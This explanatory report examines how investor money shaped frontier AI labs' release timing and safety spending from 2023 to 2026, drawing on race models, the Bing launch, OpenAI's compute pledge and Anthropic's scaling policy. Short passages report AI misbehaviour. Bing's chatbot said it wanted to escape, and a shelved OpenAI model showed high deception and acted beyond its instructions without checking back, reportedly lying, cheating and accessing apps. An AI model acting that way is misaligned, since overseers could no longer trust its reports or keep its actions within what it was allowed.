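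Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust under the new structure. Anthropic may have created the employees' Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters, partly for this purpose. If he is right, founders and employees can remove the trust, though outside investors cannot. A similar alliance defeated OpenAI's board in November 2023 without any formal right to do so. Anthropic's employees also own shares whose value depends on the company's growth, so investors' interests could still influence the trust through them.

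## Did the money make labs release models sooner?

The dispute at OpenAI showed that investors could help decide who ran a lab, but it is harder to tell whether they changed how fast labs released models. Money can bring a release forward by paying for a model the lab could not otherwise have trained yet. It did that for GPT-4, because OpenAI trained the model on supercomputers that Microsoft had built and that donations could not have paid for. Critics of the 2023 deals worried more that investors would push labs to spend less time testing models they had already trained.

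OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released ChatGPT that November, so the largest deal, the $10 billion that Microsoft promised in January 2023, paid for neither. If investors hurried the releases of early 2023, they did it through earlier money and contracts, or through OpenAI's hope of getting the next investment.

### A model of the race

The best-known formal argument that competition makes developers careless is older than OpenAI. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model uses these quantities:

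- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- s is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is the enmity between teams. At 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting precautions.

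Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because a rival's AI would have worked with probability s and the team would then have lost e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

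s = μ ÷ (e × n).

If μ is at least e × n, the labs take full precautions (s = 1). With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two labs choose s = 1. Five labs choose s = 1 ÷ (0.5 × 5) = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The table also shows the results when labs know more, using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for those cases.

| Number of labs | Nobody knows any lab's capability | Each lab knows only its own | Every lab knows everyone's |
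|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because a lab that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. When every lab's capability is public, the leader's precautions (s) equal its lead over the second lab divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 0.5, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses s = 0.2, and one that is 0.5 ahead can choose complete safety (s = 1).

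By this reasoning, the effect of investment depends on which labs receive it. Investors who backed nine or more challengers in 2023 increased the number of competing labs, while money concentrated on one lab would have widened its lead. Anthropic's forecast that nobody could catch the leaders would then describe the safer outcome. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

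Armstrong and colleagues thought that merging teams was the most useful way to reduce their number. OpenAI's 2018 charter made a related promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Tech Brew reports that this clause was the main safety demand of Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, during Microsoft's 2019 investment. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger, which gave an investor formal power to keep OpenAI in the race. No occasion to use the veto has become public.

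The model assumes a single race with one prize and one possible disaster. Real labs release a new AI model every few months, and a bad one can drive customers away. Armstrong and colleagues leave out this commercial reason to be careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) claims only that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages".

### When cheaper computing makes labs safer

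Labs in that model do not buy anything, so it cannot show what happens when an investor supplies computing at a discount. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, added a market for computing, a month after Microsoft's deal. They give OpenAI's partnership with Azure as an example of the subsidies they have in mind. Each lab divides the computing it buys between performance (p) and safety (s):

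p = B × Xₚ^β and s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ).

Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of computing used for performance and safety. A and B are constants, and α and β measure how quickly extra computing improves safety and performance. The variable s is the odds that the lab avoids a disaster, so s = 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90 per cent chance. The important term, θ, measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves.

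If a lab doubles both kinds of computing, s changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). When α = β = 0.5 and θ = 2, the factor is 0.71, so odds of 9 to 1 (90 per cent) fall to 6.4 to 1 (86 per cent). If θ is 0.5 instead, the factor is 1.19 and the odds rise to 10.7 to 1 (91 per cent). Jensen and colleagues find that for identical labs, cheaper computing lowers safety when θ is greater than α/β and raises it when θ is smaller. Nobody has reliably measured θ for frontier models. In one early study they cite, helpful and harmless language models improved similarly as they grew, which is mildly encouraging.

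A moderate discount for only one lab can make everyone less safe, because the other labs neglect safety to keep up. A discount so large that the others cannot compete makes a disaster very unlikely, because the favoured lab no longer has to hurry and can spend its cheap computing on safety. Jensen and colleagues also found that subsidising a lab that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often reduces safety. This counts against the hope of some of Anthropic's early backers that funding a careful lab would make the field safer. These results are patterns found by solving the model numerically for many sets of values, and they have not been proven to hold in every case.

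In 2023 Microsoft subsidised OpenAI while Amazon and Google subsidised Anthropic, and neither lab got too far ahead for its rivals to catch up. Under the model, this seems close to the worst way to spend the money if θ is high.

### Microsoft hurries Bing

Microsoft opened a preview of its new Bing search engine, with a built-in chatbot, on 7 February 2023, 15 days after announcing its investment. Within about a week, the chatbot told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. Microsoft and OpenAI rushed to reassure the public (Fortune, 2023), and Microsoft cut conversations to five questions each. In March, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on GPT-4 for five weeks (Fortune, 2023), so the public had been using the model before OpenAI announced it.

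OpenAI warned Microsoft, its investor, that connecting GPT-4 to Bing too quickly could produce inaccurate and unpredictable answers, according to Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing's bizarre AI responses*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. Microsoft hurried the release against OpenAI's advice.

Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India some months earlier, without approval from the joint safety board it had with OpenAI to review such releases. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet relaying a *New Yorker* investigation, adds that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which recounts Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, says Altman did not tell the company's directors. One of them, Tasha McCauley, heard about the test informally after a board meeting.

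Microsoft at first denied that the Indian test had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that it had. In February 2023 it had told Semafor only that it began testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. Users there had apparently seen the chatbot behave strangely months before Roose did, so Microsoft had some warning.

Microsoft's ambition for its own product explains the timing of both releases better than a wish for a return on its OpenAI stake. Nadella said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." The *New York Times* reported in April 2023 that Microsoft executive Sam Schillace had written to colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things they could fix later. He thought the first company to introduce such a product would win in the long run.

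But Microsoft could act on this ambition only because its investment came with a licence to use OpenAI's models. A venture fund could have pressed OpenAI to launch early, but it could not have launched GPT-4 itself. Strategic investors can also influence timing through contracts, such as the one that barred a lab from releasing a model before it was available on its partner's cloud.

The Decoder, a technology news site, gave the best defence of the Bing launch. It argued that society learns to live with large AI models only by using them, and that an early release may bring sensible rules sooner. This is partly persuasive, because the failures were public and did no known lasting damage, and Microsoft responded within days. But the argument does not excuse the Indian test, because people cannot learn much from a trial when nobody tells them or the safety board what they are testing.

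### OpenAI's own releases

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, about seven months after training it, and said it had spent six of those months making the model safer. Its release documentation named faster competition among labs as one of the risks. Forecasters OpenAI had recruited expected that waiting another six months would reduce this risk, but OpenAI did not wait that long. Seven months was still a long wait by the industry's later standards, and there is no public sign that an investor shortened it, although Bing's users had the model for the last five weeks.

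OpenAI released ChatGPT with much less formality. Shivon Zilis, who was a director at the time, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the board "voiced extreme concern" about its release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis is close to Musk, who was suing OpenAI, but other former directors have also complained that they were not told about the release.

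Microsoft's $100 million revenue target gave OpenAI a reason to release products sooner, but it doesn't explain ChatGPT's launch well, since the chatbot was free. Competition is a better explanation. The *New York Times* reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's executives had feared another company would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready.

In late 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Murati testified under oath that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board. According to Peters in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had been OpenAI's general counsel, found that his account did not match Altman's, and made sure the model went through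 the safety board.

So that model did not bypass the review, although some retellings suggest it did. Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related", and no testimony connects the episode with an investor's request. It looks like someone was impatient to release a product, but it is unclear who.

### Why Anthropic waited, then released Claude

Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4, after holding it back for most of a year. Anthropic said it released Claude because the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed, and this was mostly due to ChatGPT. Competition from rivals is therefore the best explanation for the timing.

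Anthropic's finances had also changed. It held Claude back when its money came largely from donors to causes connected with AI risk, and released it shortly before asking commercial investors for more. Having a product on sale could have made that money easier to raise. Both causes favored a release, and no published document separates their effects. The year of waiting does suggest that a lab can delay a release when its backers don't expect early sales.

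### Google and Meta

Google and Meta funded their models from their own profits, which were about $60 billion and $23 billion respectively in 2022. If outside investors were the main reason labs rushed releases, these two companies should have released models more slowly than investor-funded labs did.

Google was very slow to release a chatbot at first. It showed a chatbot model called LaMDA in May 2021 but let the public try it only in a tightly limited test. In December 2022 its executives told staff that Google had more reputation to lose than a start-up. It then hurried to announce its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft's Bing event. In an advertisement released with the announcement, Bard made a mistake about a space telescope. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

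Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023. In April, Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, the Google executive in charge of reviewing AI products, had overruled her staff's assessment that Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that she had passed the concerns to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch. Google's behaviour fits the results of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which players who were losing took more risks. In that game, two players who are always careful earn 59 each, while a reckless player facing a careful one earns about 122 if no disaster follows. Staying careful against a careful opponent is therefore the better choice only if the risk of disaster from recklessness is above 51.5 per cent.

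Meta was already rushing releases before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In November 2022 it put Galactica, a language model for scientists, online, but withdrew the demo after three days because it produced convincing nonsense. Meta finished training its next model, LLaMA, in early 2023 and released it to approved researchers on 24 February. Meta sold no cloud computing and had no popular chatbot to defend, so the best explanation for its speed is its researchers' habit of publishing quickly, along with some rivalry.

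The table ranks the four models by how long their developers had them before general release, not counting small tests such as the one in India. The dates come mainly from the companies' own announcements.

| Model | Main source of money | Working version | First release | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, as Bard | Google's profits | May 2021 | March 2023 | 22 months |
| Claude | Bankman-Fried and other individual backers | Spring 2022 | March 2023 | 10 to 12 months |
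| GPT-4 | Microsoft | August 2022 | February 2023, in Bing | About 6 months |
| LLaMA | Meta's profits | Early 2023 | February 2023, to researchers | Weeks |

The longest and shortest waits before release were at the two self-funded companies. Four models are too few to prove anything, but in these cases the source of the money did not determine how long a developer waited.

Google is also a poor control group. It hurried because of ChatGPT and Bing, and OpenAI could not have built the models behind them without Microsoft's money. An investment in one lab can therefore speed up a rival that received none of the money. This indirect effect was probably the financing's largest effect on release dates in 2023, and Nadella's remark suggests that Microsoft intended it. Google also faced pressure from its own investors. Alphabet's shareholders could not stop a launch, but they had shown Google's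 managers how much a poor response to Microsoft might cost.

### The pause letter and Hogarth's essay

On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter to all AI labs. It asked them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and described them as "locked in an out-of-control race". More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The letter blamed the labs for the race and did not discuss who was funding it.

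No leading lab announced a pause. Altman said in April that the letter calling for a six-month pause lacked technical detail about where to pause, and that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers, who had written a well-known critique of large language models, objected that the letter focused on hypothetical future AI and neglected the harm companies were already doing. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could kill everyone, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short.

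Musk's signature on the pause letter drew the most suspicion. He had registered xAI in Nevada less than two weeks earlier and was soon raising money for it. A lab that is behind gains the most when the leaders pause, especially if it can keep hiring and buying chips. Musk's conflict of interest doesn't make the letter wrong, and most signatories had no lab to promote, but it shows why OpenAI would not have trusted a voluntary pause.

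In April 2023, Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, linked the AI race to its funding in the *Financial Times* essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. He described a few companies competing for capital, computing and talent while understanding little of what they were building. Hogarth owned a small stake in Anthropic, which he credited with serious safety work but thought was caught in the same race as OpenAI and DeepMind. He wrote that he would no longer invest in companies that added to the race, and proposed that governments confine the most dangerous research to a single secure institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

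A boycott by one investor would have achieved little while so many others were eager to invest. Hogarth's proposal for a single institution avoids this objection, and it would reduce the number of competitors, n in the race model, to one. But every large government would have to agree to it, or the race would continue elsewhere. The essay is valuable evidence about 2023 because Hogarth, a shareholder, was writing against his own financial interest. However, he described the pressure in general terms and gave no example of an investor asking a lab to release a model early. Two months later the British government put him in charge of its new taskforce on AI safety.

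### The delays of 2026

Large investments do not always stop a lab from holding back a model. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI, one of the best-funded labs, confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s report.

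Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was a sacrifice for OpenAI, but probably not a large one. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before. So it had a new flagship to sell while it worked on a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November. A lab with a single ageing product would have found it much harder to wait.

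Anthropic delayed a model at an earlier stage of development. Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

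Greater fear of disaster may explain both decisions better than any change in funding. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Both firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, the leader pauses out of self-interest until safety research catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Amodei had called in September for labs to slow down, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had voiced support, which may have changed what the labs expected of each other.

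Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms can sustain restraint less easily when they hide their newest capabilities, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases the danger. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their precautions only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, and each can respond when the other stops showing restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's analysis fits frontier labs better because the labs release models repeatedly.

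Having money made the 2026 delays easier for the labs. Amodei announced Anthropic's delay ten days after its share offering closed, when the company had new capital and the founders held a majority of the general vote. In early 2023, Anthropic's largest backer was bankrupt and the company had yet to raise its next round, so it could hardly have told investors that it was postponing the model they were paying for.

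## What the labs spent on safety, 2023 to 2026

Delaying a model is one way to spend money on safety, though the lost sales are hard to see. Labs also pay safety researchers, give them computing power, and make grants to people outside the lab. These expenses can be counted in principle, but the labs have published only scattered figures that measure different things.

### Why the figures are not comparable

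Much safety work also improves the product. Training models on human rankings of their answers grew out of research on making AI do what people want, and it helped make ChatGPT popular. A lab could record the cost as safety, product development or both. Anthropic wrote in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that its safety research has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value", which is why it keeps that research inside the company.

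If a lab spends 5 per cent of its research budget on safety work with no commercial use and another 15 per cent on work that helps both safety and sales, it can truthfully report its safety spending as either 5 or 20 per cent. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose rules for limiting the computing that labs spend on making models more capable. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, because companies might otherwise relabel their projects to escape the limit. A lab reporting its own safety spending has an incentive to count doubtful cases as safety work instead.

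Headcounts are an ambiguous measure of safety spending because they depend on which teams a lab calls safety teams. Testing time is ambiguous too, since the six months OpenAI spent on GPT-4 before its release also made the model more accurate and easier to direct. Computing is easier to check because it runs on physical machines that keep records. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. The best-known promise about safety spending was also a promise to provide computing.

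### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. Its goal was to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Existing methods relied on people judging a model's answers, which stops working when people can no longer tell good answers from bad. The team planned to build an AI researcher about as capable as a human one and then scale up its work, which would require vast amounts of computing power.

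In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised superalignment research "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This meant a fifth of the compute OpenAI had already secured, but it was easy to misread as a fifth of all its compute. The South China Morning Post described it as a fifth of what OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which would make the pledge grow as OpenAI bought more. Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). That was true in July 2023, but OpenAI was about to buy far more compute.

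Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, reported in January 2026 that its computing capacity had been 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Suppose the 0.2 gigawatts is what OpenAI had secured when it made the pledge. A team that used 20 per cent of it all the time would have 0.04 gigawatts. By 2025 that would be

0.04 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 2.1 per cent

of OpenAI's computing. The pledge could also mean 5 per cent a year, adding up to 20 per cent of one year's capacity. The table shows both readings, with the assumption that capacity tripled again in 2026.

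| Year | OpenAI's capacity | Safety share at 20% of 2023 capacity each year | Safety share at 5% of 2023 capacity each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| 2026 (assumed) | 5.7 GW | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Over the four years, the pledge comes to about 1.9 per cent of OpenAI's computing on the generous reading and 0.5 per cent on the less generous one. These shares would be higher if "secured" included machines OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. They would be lower if the table counted operations instead of electrical power, because newer chips perform more operations per watt.

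The team itself did not know which reading was right. A person familiar with its work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that OpenAI had never told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. The pledge could even have meant 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. About half a dozen people told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20 per cent of OpenAI's July 2023 computing power. OpenAI set its computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets. Executives routinely turned down the team's requests.

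Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups. Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about the computing power. Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike publicly and wrote that "we need to keep elevating our safety work". They described an approach based mainly on testing models under development, with less emphasis on theoretical work on much more powerful future systems. Those research priorities are reasonable, but they do not explain what happened to the 20 per cent.

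The reports do not prove that OpenAI had broken the pledge by then. Only ten months of the four years had passed, and at 5 per cent a year the work should have received a little over 4 per cent of the computing secured by July 2023. OpenAI had also promised the computing to the problem of aligning superintelligence and expected many teams to contribute, so it could claim to be keeping the pledge through other teams. But it had called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet", and refusing that team's requests and then closing it was at least inconsistent with the pledge's purpose. Kahn's sources were anonymous, though Leike confirmed the shortage under his own name.

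It is less clear that investors caused the shortage. Five of the informants said it worsened after the board dispute of November 2023, when Sutskever lost his influence, while another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. Customers also needed the chips. A chip used to serve ChatGPT users earns money immediately and one used for safety research normally doesn't, so a lab that has to show revenue before its next funding round has more reason to use its chips for customers. Investors could plausibly affect safety research this way without mentioning it, but no published document shows that this was why the executives refused.

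### The $10 million safety fund

In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a fund for safety research outside their companies, through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group they had founded that summer. The fund started with just over $10 million, and the four companies paid only part of it. Several philanthropists also contributed, including Jaan Tallinn and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

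Stanford's original estimate of private investment in generative AI that year was $25.2 billion. The fund was

$10 million ÷ $25.2 billion ≈ 0.04 per cent

of that, or 4 cents for every $100. At $30,000 each, the whole fund would have bought about 330 of Nvidia's H100 chips, when Inflection alone was planning a cluster of 22,000.

The comparison exaggerates the neglect of safety, because the labs did most of their safety work themselves and the fund paid only for outside research. In December OpenAI also announced $10 million of grants for research on aligning superhuman systems, partly funded by Schmidt. But outside researchers, unlike lab employees, can criticise a lab without risking their jobs, and even with both programmes they received less than a tenth of 1 per cent of what investors put into the industry that year.

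### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to safety measures but set no budget for them. The policy divided models into AI Safety Levels according to how dangerous they could be, and listed the security and safeguards that each level required. Anthropic would test models for dangerous abilities during training, after every fourfold increase in computing and at least every three months. If a model reached a level whose safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training more powerful models or delay releasing them until the safeguards were ready.

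This public promise was also a warning to investors that Anthropic might one day stop developing the models they were paying for. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and said its partners would keep access to existing models in the meantime. These commitments were already public when Amazon announced its investment of up to $4 billion six days later.

The policy also gave investors a reason to pay for safety. If Anthropic had to have safeguards in place before training its next model, work on them would help the company grow. This incentive lasts only while the lab believes it would otherwise have to stop training, and a lab that can rewrite its own policy may not believe that.

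| Date | Change to the policy |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic lengthened the three-month testing interval to six months and made the requirements more flexible |
| May 2025 | It narrowed the security standard for the third level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, then applied that level to a model, Claude Opus 4, for the first time |
| February 2026 | It dropped the promise to stop on its own if safeguards were not ready, and promised regular public risk reports and published safety goals instead |

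The last change mattered most. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* magazine that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors went ahead. The argument has some merit, since a pause by one careful lab could leave the field to less careful ones, but Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors and made the promise anyway. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the industry, said that Anthropic was now dropping a "veneer of safety". She also thought the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots were already doing.

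Anthropic had raised $30 billion less than two weeks before the February change to its policy. No evidence has emerged that investors asked for the change, and Kaplan attributed it to competition. But investors financed most of the competitors, so their money may have weakened the policy without any request from Anthropic's own investors.

By October, Mowshowitz had read the share prospectus as showing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. But at the end of November, Anthropic postponed its next large training run on its own. It chose this delay, whereas in 2023 it had said in advance when it would have to stop.

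### What venture firms asked for

Few investors have publicly asked a lab to spend more on safety. On 14 November 2023, after most of the year's money had been invested, more than 35 venture firms signed voluntary commitments on responsible AI from Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit. Hemant Taneja, the chief executive of General Catalyst, had helped found the nonprofit, and his firm had co-led Adept's $350 million round that March.

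The signatories agreed to make reasonable efforts to encourage good practice in the companies they backed, and to consult the commitments when choosing investments. Good practice meant building support for responsible AI within a company, being open about its products, forecasting risks and benefits, testing for safety and making regular improvements. The commitments set no minimum budget and no penalty for ignoring them, so a firm could have signed them and then financed a lab with no safety staff.

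Even so, some founders and rival investors attacked the commitments online. They argued that such rules would slow young companies down and encourage regulation that only large companies could afford. This objection has some force against mandatory rules, but a promise to make reasonable efforts seems unlikely to have burdened anyone much. a16z, which led two of the year's large rounds for model developers, did not sign the commitments.

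A survey from around the same time suggests that venture firms checked little. Amnesty International USA and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre looked at ten large venture funds investing in generative AI and two start-up accelerators. Only three of the 12 had a public commitment to responsible technology, and only one said it looked into human rights issues before investing. The survey was about human rights rather than catastrophic risks, and a firm may do more than it tells a campaign group. But funds that didn't check whether a product might harm people's rights probably didn't check how much computing its developer gave to alignment research either.

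Investors later paid more attention to Anthropic's governance, mainly because it might affect the share price. Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026) scored the company's governance at 8.0 and expected the final score to be between 5.5 and 8.5. PitchBook did not yet know whether the founders would have control or whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep its status. An investor can want answers to both questions without caring how much the company spends on safety.

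### Did the money crowd safety out or pay for it?

People who think investment crowded out safety can point to the Superalignment team and to Microsoft. In March 2023, two months after its $10 billion deal, Microsoft closed the ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's responsible AI principles. The newsletter Platformer reported that the team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven by October 2022. In a recorded meeting about that earlier cut, a Microsoft vice president said there was very high pressure from Nadella and Scott to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept a central responsible AI office and said its overall investment in responsible AI was growing. But the pressure came from an investor's own executives and affected the staff closest to the product.

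The forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* similarly argues that fundraising and competition influence Anthropic's decisions more than its safety rules do, and that the company never made clear how it would decide to stop building larger models. The February 2026 change fits that argument well.

The opposite claim is that investors paid for research no small lab could have done. In December 2023, for example, OpenAI's Superalignment team published experiments in which a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised the training of GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. On language tasks, the resulting model performed about as well as GPT-3.5, far better than its supervisor. The experiments required GPT-4's weights, and no group funded by donations could have trained GPT-4. But an outside group could have run the experiments if OpenAI had given it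 access, so the example shows that some safety research needs large models, not that every safety researcher needs to work at a company that sells them.

Anthropic published better figures in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work used about 6 per cent of its computing for AI research and development in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research carried out by AI systems used about 12 per cent. Anthropic made the estimate itself, using its own definition of safety, and published no earlier figure for comparison.

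Safety's share of all Anthropic's computing must be smaller than 6 per cent, because that estimate leaves out the machines that serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented example of a lab's disclosure, in which research and development uses 68 per cent of all computing. At that rate, 6 per cent of research and development computing is about 4 per cent of the total.

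It is still a lot of money. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and it spent 55 per cent of that, about $9 billion, on computing and infrastructure. If research took between half and two thirds of this and safety took 6 per cent of the research, then safety computing cost roughly

$9 billion × (0.50 to 0.67) × 0.06 ≈ $270 million to $360 million

in six months. OpenAI's donors gave $137 million in cash to the original nonprofit altogether. So the claim that investors' money made much more safety research possible is very likely correct for Anthropic, even if the estimate is wrong by half.

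But each dollar of safety computing came with almost $16 of computing for other AI research, so which claim is right depends on whether the amount of safety research matters more than its share. If researchers need a certain number of experiments to solve a problem, the amount matters more, and a rich lab that spends 6 per cent of its research computing budget on safety is far better than a poor one that spends half. If each improvement in capability creates new problems that take more work to solve, the share matters more. The conclusions of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's model depend on much the same question, which nobody has yet answered with measurements.

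Anthropic wrote that it would expect its figures to change if the labs coordinated on slowing down. It did not say in which direction, though the purpose of coordinating would be to leave more time and computing for safety. If safety's share would rise, Anthropic now gives safety a smaller share than it would choose without competitors. That is close to what critics mean by crowding out, but the immediate cause would be rival labs rather than Anthropic's own shareholders.

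Independent assessments also suggest that money alone does not make labs careful. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the pause letter, sends labs a questionnaire on matters such as whistleblowing policies, and expert reviewers grade the labs on their answers and on public evidence. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta each a D. No lab received more than a D for its plans to control much more capable future systems. Meta could have paid for almost any safety programme out of its profits, and xAI had raised over $20 billion in shares and debt, so a shortage of money does not explain their grades. The two labs that relied most on investors in 2023 received the highest grades, which counts against the simplest version of the crowding-out argument.

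The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) shows why higher safety spending would not satisfy some critics. In November, the nonprofit and other signatories accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. They object to how Anthropic uses the computing it does not devote to safety. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

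### What Anthropic tells its shareholders

On the first page of its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic told buyers of its shares that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance stockholders' interests against its public purpose, now "the long-term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026) found in Delaware state documents that the company's first charter, from 2021, gave the purpose as humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Neither wording implies any particular amount of safety spending.

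Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed more than shareholders' interests when Elon Musk offered to buy Twitter (Ortutay, 2026). Twitter's directors might have thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, Gadinis said, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. The article, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, also reports that experts think Anthropic has wide freedom to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

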